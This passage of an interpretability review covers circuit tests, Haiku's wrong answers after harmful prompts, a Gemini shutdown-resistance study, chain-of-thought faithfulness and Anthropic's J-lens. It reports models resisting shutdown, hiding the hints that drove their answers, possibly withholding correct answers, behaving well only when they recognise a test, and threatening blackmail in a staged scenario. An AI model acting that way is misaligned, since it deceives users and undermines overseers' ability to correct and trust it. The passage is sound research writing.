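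The agents also had to assign each part one of five labels, such as "aggregator" for a part that combines information from several positions. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose correctly for 79% of the 163 parts. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The agents' written descriptions of how each part contributed were less accurate. The best average score was 0.59, where 1 means fully correct. The agent that achieved it, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, nevertheless described the overall task correctly for 83% of the circuits.

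Most failures came from testing rather than poor initial ideas. The agents designed incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed, or reached no conclusion. The GPT-5.4 agent designed the most sound tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

These circuits have fewer than two parts on average, so the benchmark is much easier than explaining 26 interacting heads. Khan and colleagues also tried a ten-part circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. The descriptions were judged only on whether they agreed with a published account.

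### Several explanations for one network

So far we have assumed that there is one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough for every possible circuit to be listed. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

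The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that each gave the right answer every time on their own. On average, each circuit had more than 500 possible interpretations in terms of simple logical steps. The researchers then tried the opposite approach, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose states matched the steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000.

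There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to language models. The network has only two inputs, so a circuit can reproduce its behaviour by getting four cases right. Matching the full network's answers also tests only faithfulness. If a network has many circuits that each do the whole task, most would probably fail a test of completeness. Finally, training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, and a language model learns far more than that.

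Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but they want someone to show why the problem would disappear. Some evidence that it persists comes from a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, cited by Rai and colleagues, in which several circuits with little overlap could support the same task in a language model.

An explanation arguably doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two explanations both predict what a model will do and how to change it, an engineer can use either. This is less helpful to someone who wants to know which steps the model actually took. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for every part that an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

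To test whether a language model uses a known algorithm, researchers check whether making the same change in both has the same effect. For example, a simple algorithm for completing "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" could store which of the two names is repeated, here the second, and output the other, "Mary". Replacing the stored value with the one from a sentence that repeats the first name makes the algorithm output "John". To make the same change in the model, researchers train a map that translates its activations into new coordinates and assign some of these to the stored value. They replace those coordinates with the ones from the other sentence, translate back and let the model continue. If the model also answers "John", that is evidence that it uses the algorithm.

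Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test means very little if the map can be as complicated as we like. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it. This is possible because a network's activations usually differ for every input, so a powerful enough map can identify the input from them and write in whatever activations lead to the desired answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

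Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, including untrained versions with random weights. With a flexible map, the random models matched the algorithm on 100% of tests. The tests used new sentences of the same kind as those used to train the map, so checking on held-out data would not have exposed the problem.

The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not compute much from them. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's ability to do the task, as it should in a useful test. But restricting the maps this way assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues point to the helix for numbers as evidence that models don't always do so. They see no principled way to decide how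 complex a map to allow. An easy check is to fit the same map to a copy of the model with random weights, since a map that fits both equally well is not evidence about what the trained model learned.

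## Why explaining a behaviour does not explain the reasoning behind it

If a circuit passed every test in the last section, we would know which parts of a model cause one output rather than a chosen alternative on a certain set of prompts. We might still not know what those parts represent, which considerations determined the output, or whether the model would arrive at its output the same way on other prompts.

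When an assistant recommends a restaurant for dinner with a vegetarian friend, even a correct circuit for its choice might not show whether it based that choice on the meatless dishes, the order of the restaurants or how warmly the user described each one.

### How the gap arises

Much of the gap comes from the contrasting prompt. In an invented example, two things affect the assistant's choice of restaurant. Meatless dishes add 3 points to a restaurant's score, and coming second adds 1. The logit difference is the second restaurant's score minus the first's.

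| Restaurants with meatless dishes | From the menus | From the order | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the first | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If researchers patch between the first two prompts, they will find the parts that carry information about the menus. The parts that respond to order have the same values in both prompts, so patching them changes nothing. The resulting circuit accounts for the whole change of 6 points. But when both restaurants have meatless dishes, the answer depends only on order, which the circuit doesn't explain. A different pair of prompts would have revealed the effect of order, but researchers would have needed to suspect that effect already to choose that pair.

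Scoring a single token also doesn't explain why the assistant recommended anything at all. A circuit averaged over many prompts doesn't show whether the menu or the order determined the output in a particular case.

Finally, people (or other language models) supply the labels for features. Researchers labelled one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters someone. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) points out that one can flatter people without having any concept of flattery. The label may therefore describe a habit of the model rather than a factor in its reasoning.

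The vision scientist David Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. The *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and why, the *algorithmic* level how it represents and solves the problem, and the *implementational* level the physical material it runs on. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that we seem to know all three for a language model, since engineers chose the training objective, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the hardware. But this knowledge doesn't let anyone predict what the model will be able to do.

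The training objective doesn't tell us whether the assistant is solving the problem "find somewhere a vegetarian can eat" or "name the last restaurant mentioned". Two different problems can have the same answer on every prompt that researchers test. Circuits mostly explain the model at a lower level, by showing which parts produce the behaviour and, in good cases, what steps those parts carry out.

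### Wrong answers after a harmful request

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied a behaviour where the difference matters. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions written for an experiment. When each question was preceded by a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model still picked an option, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

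They considered three explanations:

1. The harmful sentence changes which answer the model takes to be true.
2. The model still finds and fetches the right answer, but a later layer switches it.
3. Features involved in refusal stop the attention heads from fetching the right answer.

To test the first, Goel and colleagues used the "correct answer" features described earlier, which are normally active on the right option. The harmful sentence made these features less active overall. But in about 93% of cases they were more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model usually seems to have identified the right answer. They left the other 7% for future work.

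The attention heads that fetch the answer often attended to the wrong option and passed on its letter. If a later layer had switched the answer, these heads should still have attended more to the right option. The problem therefore arises in the heads or before them.

For the third explanation, the researchers split the heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues had done. After the harmful sentence, the "correct answer" features still match the features for needing a multiple-choice answer, but another pairing lowers attention. It combines a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which becomes active where the model is about to answer, with "harm detection" features on the options. On ordinary text, "refuse and redirect" is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative.

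In one of the heads, this pairing's effect on attention was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features themselves.

They then *steered* the model, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs. Subtracting the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Subtracting it only from the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

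Steering the harm-detection feature gave less consistent results. Adding it to the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, but subtracting it from the right option did not reliably do so. Goel and colleagues suggest that several harm features may be involved, so suppressing one isn't enough. They also found that error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they haven't worked out.

### Deliberate withholding or a side effect?

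Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether the behaviour was strategic, meaning that Haiku knows the answer and reasons through several steps about how to withhold it to protect someone. Their evidence shows where the right answer gets lost, but it fits at least two explanations of why this happens.

On the first account, the model judges that the right answer would help the user cause harm, and withholds it by picking the wrong one. On the second, the wrong answer is a side effect of further training that taught the model to steer away from dangerous material. In a multiple-choice question, this habit draws attention away from whichever option looks more dangerous, so the model gives the letter of the other one.

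The accuracy of 48.1% doesn't support deliberate withholding. With two options, guessing would give about 50%, and a model that consistently hid the right answer would score close to zero. However, the average could come from a model that deliberately withholds about half the answers and answers the rest honestly.

The model probably isn't just guessing, though, because attention weights depend on the differences between scores. Suppose the right option normally scores 3 and the wrong one 1. If harm detection lowers both by 2, the right option still leads by 2, and their relative attention weights stay the same. The wrong option can win only if harm detection lowers the right option's score by more, for example by 4 while lowering the wrong one's by 1, which gives −1 and 0. So if this pairing is responsible, the model must be treating the right option as more harmful, at least on the questions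 it gets wrong.

Both accounts allow for that. The 81% result is more informative, because the model gave the right answer once the wrong one looked more harmful. This counts against the idea that the model aimed to keep the truth from the user, although it would fit a broader aim of choosing the less harmful option.

The harmful sentences don't affect the base model, which still scores 100%. So the behaviour depends on the training that turned the base model into an assistant. Goel and colleagues don't know whether that training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. Either possibility is compatible with both accounts, because training could teach a model to withhold answers or to avoid dangerous text.

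Some further experiments could help to decide between them:

- **Make the answer useless for the harm.** The user could say that they want to poison a neighbour and then ask which of two cities is the capital of France. A model that withholds help has no reason to get this wrong. If accuracy falls just as far, the harmful sentence is disturbing the model in some more general way.
- **Make the wrong option sound worse.** If the right answer sounds harmless and the wrong one sounds dangerous, a model that avoids dangerous text should answer correctly. A model that hides the truth should still answer wrongly.
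- **Look for the aim itself.** On the withholding account, something in the model should represent the aim of keeping the answer from the user. Removing it should restore the right answer while leaving harm detection unchanged.

Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms, which the model tends not to diagnose, and when they asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. The mechanism may therefore be quite general. Nobody would call it deception when a model sends someone to a doctor, so finding the mechanism in these cases makes the side-effect account somewhat more plausible.

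Philosophers and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Critics of language models often use the distinction to argue that a high score may not reflect real ability. Millière and Buckner point out that a mistake doesn't always show that the ability is missing, either. For example, when Haiku gives a wrong answer, it usually still represents the right one internally.

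### Looking for a reason by changing the prompt

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated why a model sometimes resists being shut down. They didn't trace any circuits.

The scenario came from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Models worked through maths problems on a computer, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the computer down. Some models tried to disable the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

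Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran their own version with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each set of instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately ran the command again, so even looking at a file first counted as a failure.

| Instructions or situation | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Notice that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
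| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda got the idea for the clearer instructions by reading what the model wrote before it acted. When it had advance notice and still didn't comply, it always wrote that it had to finish the task or avoid losing its work. In 89% of these cases it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. They concluded that the model was trying to complete its task under unclear instructions. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs for each condition.

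This is better evidence about the model's reasons than a list of attention heads would be, because each change to the prompt adds or removes a consideration. The last row of the table is especially useful because Rajamanoharan and Nanda kept the original instructions and removed only the conflict with the maths task. A model with a strong drive to survive should resist shutdown in that case too, but Gemini never did.

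The effect of telling the model that shutdown takes priority is harder to interpret, because this both removes an ambiguity and gives a stronger order. One commenter below the post argued that the model may well recognise that staying on is useful for reaching its goal, but give more weight to an explicit instruction, which would also produce 100% compliance. Another replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment is no longer evidence of that general tendency. The first commenter didn't accept that the difference matters much, because a model that gets a new goal in every conversation could find the same reason to stay on each time.

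Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but they conclude that the model's behaviour depends too much on the wording for this scenario to measure such a preference. No failures in 1,000 runs is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's own clarified instructions had worked less well. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's wording.

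The Gemini study therefore has good evidence about reasons and the Haiku study has good evidence about mechanism, but neither has evidence about both. The Gemini study also relies on what the model wrote about its own thinking, although the experiments with different prompts provide a separate check.

### Closing the gap

Some researchers think the gap exists because the work is unfinished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the goal should still be to understand neural networks fully. He compares studying a model from outside to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, but together they can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks looking inside a model matters most when different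 explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they would if the model were scheming.

He also wants stricter tests. One is to replace a feature's real activations with those its written explanation predicts, and check whether the model still works. This would catch many bad labels, since "mentions vegetarian food" and "mentions salad" predict different activations. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He takes this as a sign that such tests leave plenty of room to measure progress. He also points out that the sparse circuits described earlier need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as naming the indirect object.

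More tracing would clearly help with Haiku, because it could show what activates "refuse and redirect" and what the error terms contain. But one commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even for a single question, because the researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Backup heads show that this is a practical problem. Someone would also still have to interpret a complete diagram. Even if every feature in it were accurately labelled, we could still disagree about whether the model was withholding an answer or avoiding dangerous text.

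Chalmers argues that we need a different kind of description, one that identifies a model's propositional attitudes. A *proposition* is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and a *propositional attitude* is a stance towards one, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a model that represents "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

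He proposes *thought logging*, a system that would record a model's most important propositional attitudes as it runs. *Reason logging* would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to produce, and *mechanism logging* would add the internal parts responsible. In this format, the two accounts of Haiku might look like this on a question where B is right:

| Entry | Withholding | Avoidance |
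|---|---|---|
| Judgement | B is the right answer | B is the right answer |
| Judgement | B would help the user hurt someone | B is dangerous text |
| Goal | The user doesn't get the right answer | Keep away from dangerous text |
| Output | A | A |

The same three kinds of feature ("correct answer", "harm detection" and "refuse and redirect") could appear in both logs. The logs differ in one judgement and in the goal, which the feature labels don't specify.

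Philosophers mostly rely on two principles to decide what an internal state represents. One is *information*, or what the state correlates with in the world, and the other is *use*, or what the state leads the system to do. Chalmers describes an experiment in which both support the same conclusion. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they changed the activations for a black piece on one square to those for a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

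That case works because the researchers knew the true state of the board, which they needed to train the probes. Chalmers notes that there's usually no such independent record of a model's goals. He also points out that causal tracing handles one fact at a time and only applies to something like belief, and that sparse autoencoders list concepts but don't show how they combine into propositions. He expects the project to take decades.

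A common objection is that language models don't have beliefs or desires at all. Chalmers answers that the project can use less demanding notions. A thermostat has no mind, but in some sense it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Another worry is that human categories may fit AI systems badly, and he accepts that researchers may have to refine them. He also grants that an account of a model's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better, but he claims that it won't explain why the model acted as it did.

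Nanda and others at Google DeepMind think the method should depend on the practical question. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they explain why their team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models. They were disappointed by the progress and list several obstacles, including persistent errors in learned dictionaries and models compensating for removed parts. They suspect that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy heuristics.

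They recommend starting with the simplest method that might work, such as reading the model's written reasoning or changing the prompt, and using more complicated tools only if this fails. In the Gemini study, one of their examples, they stopped after the simple methods because these had answered their question. They think a researcher shows understanding by making a prediction that could turn out wrong, preferably about the model's behaviour. "This feature represents awareness of being tested" is a weaker claim than "subtracting this feature will change how often the model misbehaves".

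A correct prediction may not show why a model behaved as it did. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, partly because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The DeepMind team considers this a success but acknowledges that the direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The team thinks this is unlikely, but the 8% figure alone isn't enough to rule it out.

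These positions differ more on how to spend research time than on what would settle the Haiku case. Chalmers's format shows where the two accounts differ. The easiest way to test them is to change the prompts, as the DeepMind team would suggest. If the results are still ambiguous, researchers will have to trace where "refuse and redirect" comes from. More tracing alone seems the least likely to settle it, because the mechanism found so far fits both accounts.

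### Four tests for a claim about reasoning

A claim about a model's reasoning needs more support than a claim about which parts matter. Four tests seem reasonable:

- **The intermediate content can be read.** If a model reached its answer through some conclusion, researchers should be able to find that conclusion in its activations or its writing before the answer appears.
- **Changing the content changes the answer as predicted.** The new answer should be specific, as when replacing Texas with California made Haiku answer "Sacramento". Just making the model worse could be the result of general damage.
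- **The model uses the content in new contexts.** Chalmers notes that after researchers edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it may advise people to fly to Rome to see it. But it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit falls short of giving it a general belief.
- **Rival accounts are excluded.** The evidence should be hard to explain if the model had reached the same answer for another reason.

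Here is how two of the claims in this section do on these tests:

| Test | Haiku withholds the answer to prevent harm | Gemini resists shutdown to finish its task |
|---|---|---|
| Content can be read | Right answer and harm, yes; the aim, no | Yes, in its written reasoning |
| Changing it has the predicted effect | Yes, but avoidance predicts the same | Yes, by changing the prompt |
| Used in new contexts | Some similar cases, with weak evidence | Same pattern in o3 and o4-mini |
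| Rivals excluded | No | A strong survival drive, mostly; a weak one, no |

The claim about Gemini does better, even though researchers never looked inside the model. Ruling out rival explanations is the hardest test for both claims, because researchers can only rule out explanations that someone has thought of, and even tiny networks can have many circuits that fit equally well. Goel and colleagues compared three explanations of where Haiku loses the right answer. They would need to compare possible reasons for the loss to find out why it happens.

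## What studies of written and unwritten reasoning show

Many language models now write a *chain of thought* before they answer. This text can explain the answer without our having to look inside the model, but only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what determined the answer. (This is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit.) A model might write that it chose the second restaurant because of the lentil curry, but it generates that sentence the same way it generates any other text, so the stated reason may not be what determined the choice. To test faithfulness, researchers compare the text with what the model computes, or change one and see what happens to the other.

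### How Haiku adds, and how it describes adding

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the answer with an attribution graph, which showed two parallel paths. One used the rough size of the two numbers to estimate a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 indicated that the total ends in 5. Together these gave 95, which was Haiku's answer. This process is closer to the overlapping heuristics found in open models than to the methods taught in school.

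When asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained nothing like a carried digit. Haiku probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, since its training data contains many explanations written by people, while it had to find its own way of predicting sums. The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer.

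Reasoning written before the answer can affect it. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples:

- Haiku had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the root is 0.8, and the graph showed it working this out. The written step was genuine.
- With the square root replaced by the cosine of a large number, which Haiku can't calculate, it still wrote down a value. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model seems to have made the value up.
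- The user asked about the cosine again, but added that they had got 4 by hand. Haiku now wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5, so the model had worked backwards.

The text reads much the same in all three cases. A reader could catch the invented cosine by checking it, but would still not know where it came from. We can't estimate how often each kind occurs from three hand-picked prompts.

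### Planted hints

Researchers measure how often models mention the reasons for their answers by planting a reason and checking whether it appears in the written reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models were not omitting the hint for brevity.

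In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These rates apply to hints, which a model can use without writing anything down. They are a poor guide to problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, because the answers to those problems depend at least partly on the written text.

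More recent models also write things that don't match their answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes two transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model works on a geometry problem whose answer is 24. It derives 24 repeatedly, complains in its reasoning that it keeps writing 48, and finally answers 48. In the other, a calculator tool is rigged to return 492 when the right answer is 491. The model reports 491 without telling the user about the discrepancy. The first transcript is stranger, because the model reasons correctly and still doesn't follow its reasoning. Neither transcript provides a rate to compare with the earlier ones.

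*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, discussed earlier, looks for patterns in attribution graphs that separate sound steps from faulty ones. A faulty step can still be faithful, as when a model makes an arithmetic mistake, writes it down and relies on it. When Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer of 4, its multiplication was correct, but the written reasoning didn't show where the 0.8 came from. To detect unfaithful steps from attribution graphs, researchers would therefore need examples where they already know what determined the answer, and planted hints are one of the few ways to get them.

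### Reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains one token, but a chain of thought may have several thousand tokens, and most of them, such as "the" or a closing bracket, are not worth explaining this way.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. The researchers stop the model just before a sentence and let it continue many times, so that it writes something different in that sentence's place. They then compare the final answers with those from runs that keep the original sentence. If 90 of 100 runs reach the right answer with the sentence and only 40 do without it, the sentence matters a great deal. A drop from 90 to 88 would mean that it hardly matters, even if it sounds important.

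In one of Bogdan and colleagues' problems, a model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model starts towards 20, then changes course after writing that it could convert the number to decimal to find the length another way. The calculations that follow are necessary, but once that sentence is written, they come out much the same in every run. More generally, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step tended to matter more than sentences that carry out a calculation.

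Resampling needs no access to the model's activations, and it avoids some of the problems with ablation because the alternatives are sentences the model might have written. But it takes a lot of compute. For a chain of thought with 100 sentences, 100 continuations from each point come to 10,000 runs. It can also underestimate a sentence's effect, because an idea missing from a continuation at one point may appear a few lines later. And it doesn't examine the model's internals, so it can show that the proposal to convert to decimal changed the outcome, but not what made the model propose it.

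*Transcoder adapters*, introduced in February 2026, address that last question by using learned features to approximate how reasoning training changes a model's MLP layers. Researchers can then trace which features lead to a behaviour such as backtracking, where a model writes "wait" and tries something else. This makes the problem smaller because researchers can set aside what the model could already do. Finding a feature that produces "wait" may still not explain why the model backtracked at a particular step.

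### Reading concepts that the model doesn't write

Models also reason without writing out the steps. Haiku answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas without writing the intermediate step, "Texas". Finding such steps with attribution graphs requires a large trained dictionary and a lot of work on each prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented a method that takes much less work, the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens.

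It improves on an older tool called the *logit lens*, which takes the residual stream partway through the model, skips the remaining layers, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a ranked list of words. This works fairly well in late layers, but in earlier ones the list is often gibberish, because the skipped layers would have changed how the information is represented before it reached the unembedding.

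The J-lens corrects for this by estimating what the later layers usually do. Suppose we nudge the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream, both at that position and at later ones. For small nudges the relationship is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, the *Jacobian*, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

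$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same or a later position. To read an activation, they apply this matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

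The matrix $W_U$ is the unembedding, "norm" rescales the stream, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens.

Averaging matters because, on a single prompt, a direction might raise the score of "spider" for some reason peculiar to that prompt. If the direction still raises the score on average over 1,000 unrelated texts, it generally makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. The lens is therefore a way to look for concepts the model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does.

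*J-Space* (2026), an independent article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two lenses on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21. "Spiders" is the J-lens's top word from layer 22 to layer 24, and then words like "legs" rank higher.

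In Claude, the readings follow a similar course. They are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, show relevant concepts in the middle, and switch to the next word at the end. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49, matching the order of the calculation. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it out. The copied text contained no arithmetic, but partway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven".

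### Swapping one concept for another

A word in the readout could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swap two concepts, "spider" and "ant", inside the model. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, so they measure how much of the activation lies along each of the two words' directions, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

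Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After the swap it answers 6, much as Haiku answered "Sacramento" once California had replaced Texas. Over 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen swaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. The earlier Dallas study lacked such success rates.

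The swap might instead work because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", so that the researchers are changing the answer directly. To check this, they compared the swap with swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

They also checked whether the J-lens had found the directions that matter or just some that happen to work. They built a second representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split each representation into a *J-space* part, made of up to 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance.

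| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the second representation | 61% |
| Everything else in it | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space part held at its normal value | 6% |

In the last and most useful row, swapping the larger part of the representation changes some answers, but almost entirely by altering the J-space part in later layers.

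The model can also use one concept to answer several different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but only 76 of 192 overall, because they worked less often for months and animals and failed all 48 times for number words. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101. The model may handle small numbers somewhere the lens doesn't reach, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the directions for words like "three". The helix that researchers found in open models makes the second explanation plausible.

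### What the model does without these concepts

For some tasks, a model can use information without needing it in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never mentions the language, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages.

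Line breaks in fixed-width text are an even clearer case. While Claude was continuing such a text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model had the count all along, but used a different route to place line breaks. Someone who read only the J-lens would have missed that mechanism, which the earlier line-break study worked out in detail.

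To see what depends on the J-space in general, they suppressed it by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the two-step questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when they used the widest range of layers.

Performance hardly changed on other tasks, including multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, judging whether a review is positive, and finding an answer in a given passage. Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the normal level of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets. The suppression altered the model's next-word predictions much less on ordinary text than on two-step questions, and the model's writing stayed fluent.

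There are reasons to treat this division with caution. Sparing the likely next words from removal helps to protect fluency. Removing more directions, or removing them in later layers, tended to make the model's replies incoherent, and Haiku 4.5 lost coherence sooner than the larger models. *J-Space* calls the effect substantial but not absolute. It is also hard to predict which tasks will suffer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Yet TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was one of the tasks that fell below Haiku's level. The result may differ from MMLU's because TriviaQA offers no options to choose from.

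On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that writing down 21 and 42 saves the model from having to hold them internally. If so, the model uses the text to solve these problems, unlike in the case of the planted hints. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out that a model can do only so many steps in a row before it has to produce a token, so hard tasks push it to write down its intermediate results (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). He expects this pressure to weaken as models manage more steps internally, and doesn't think that reading the chain of thought will work forever as a way to monitor them.

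### Does the lens find reasons?

An intermediate answer like "spider" is fairly simple to find. People who worry about AI systems would rather know why a model behaves well or badly.

Anthropic describes a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never blackmails the executive. But the lens shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model has written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these words and related ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore depend partly on recognising that the situation is staged.

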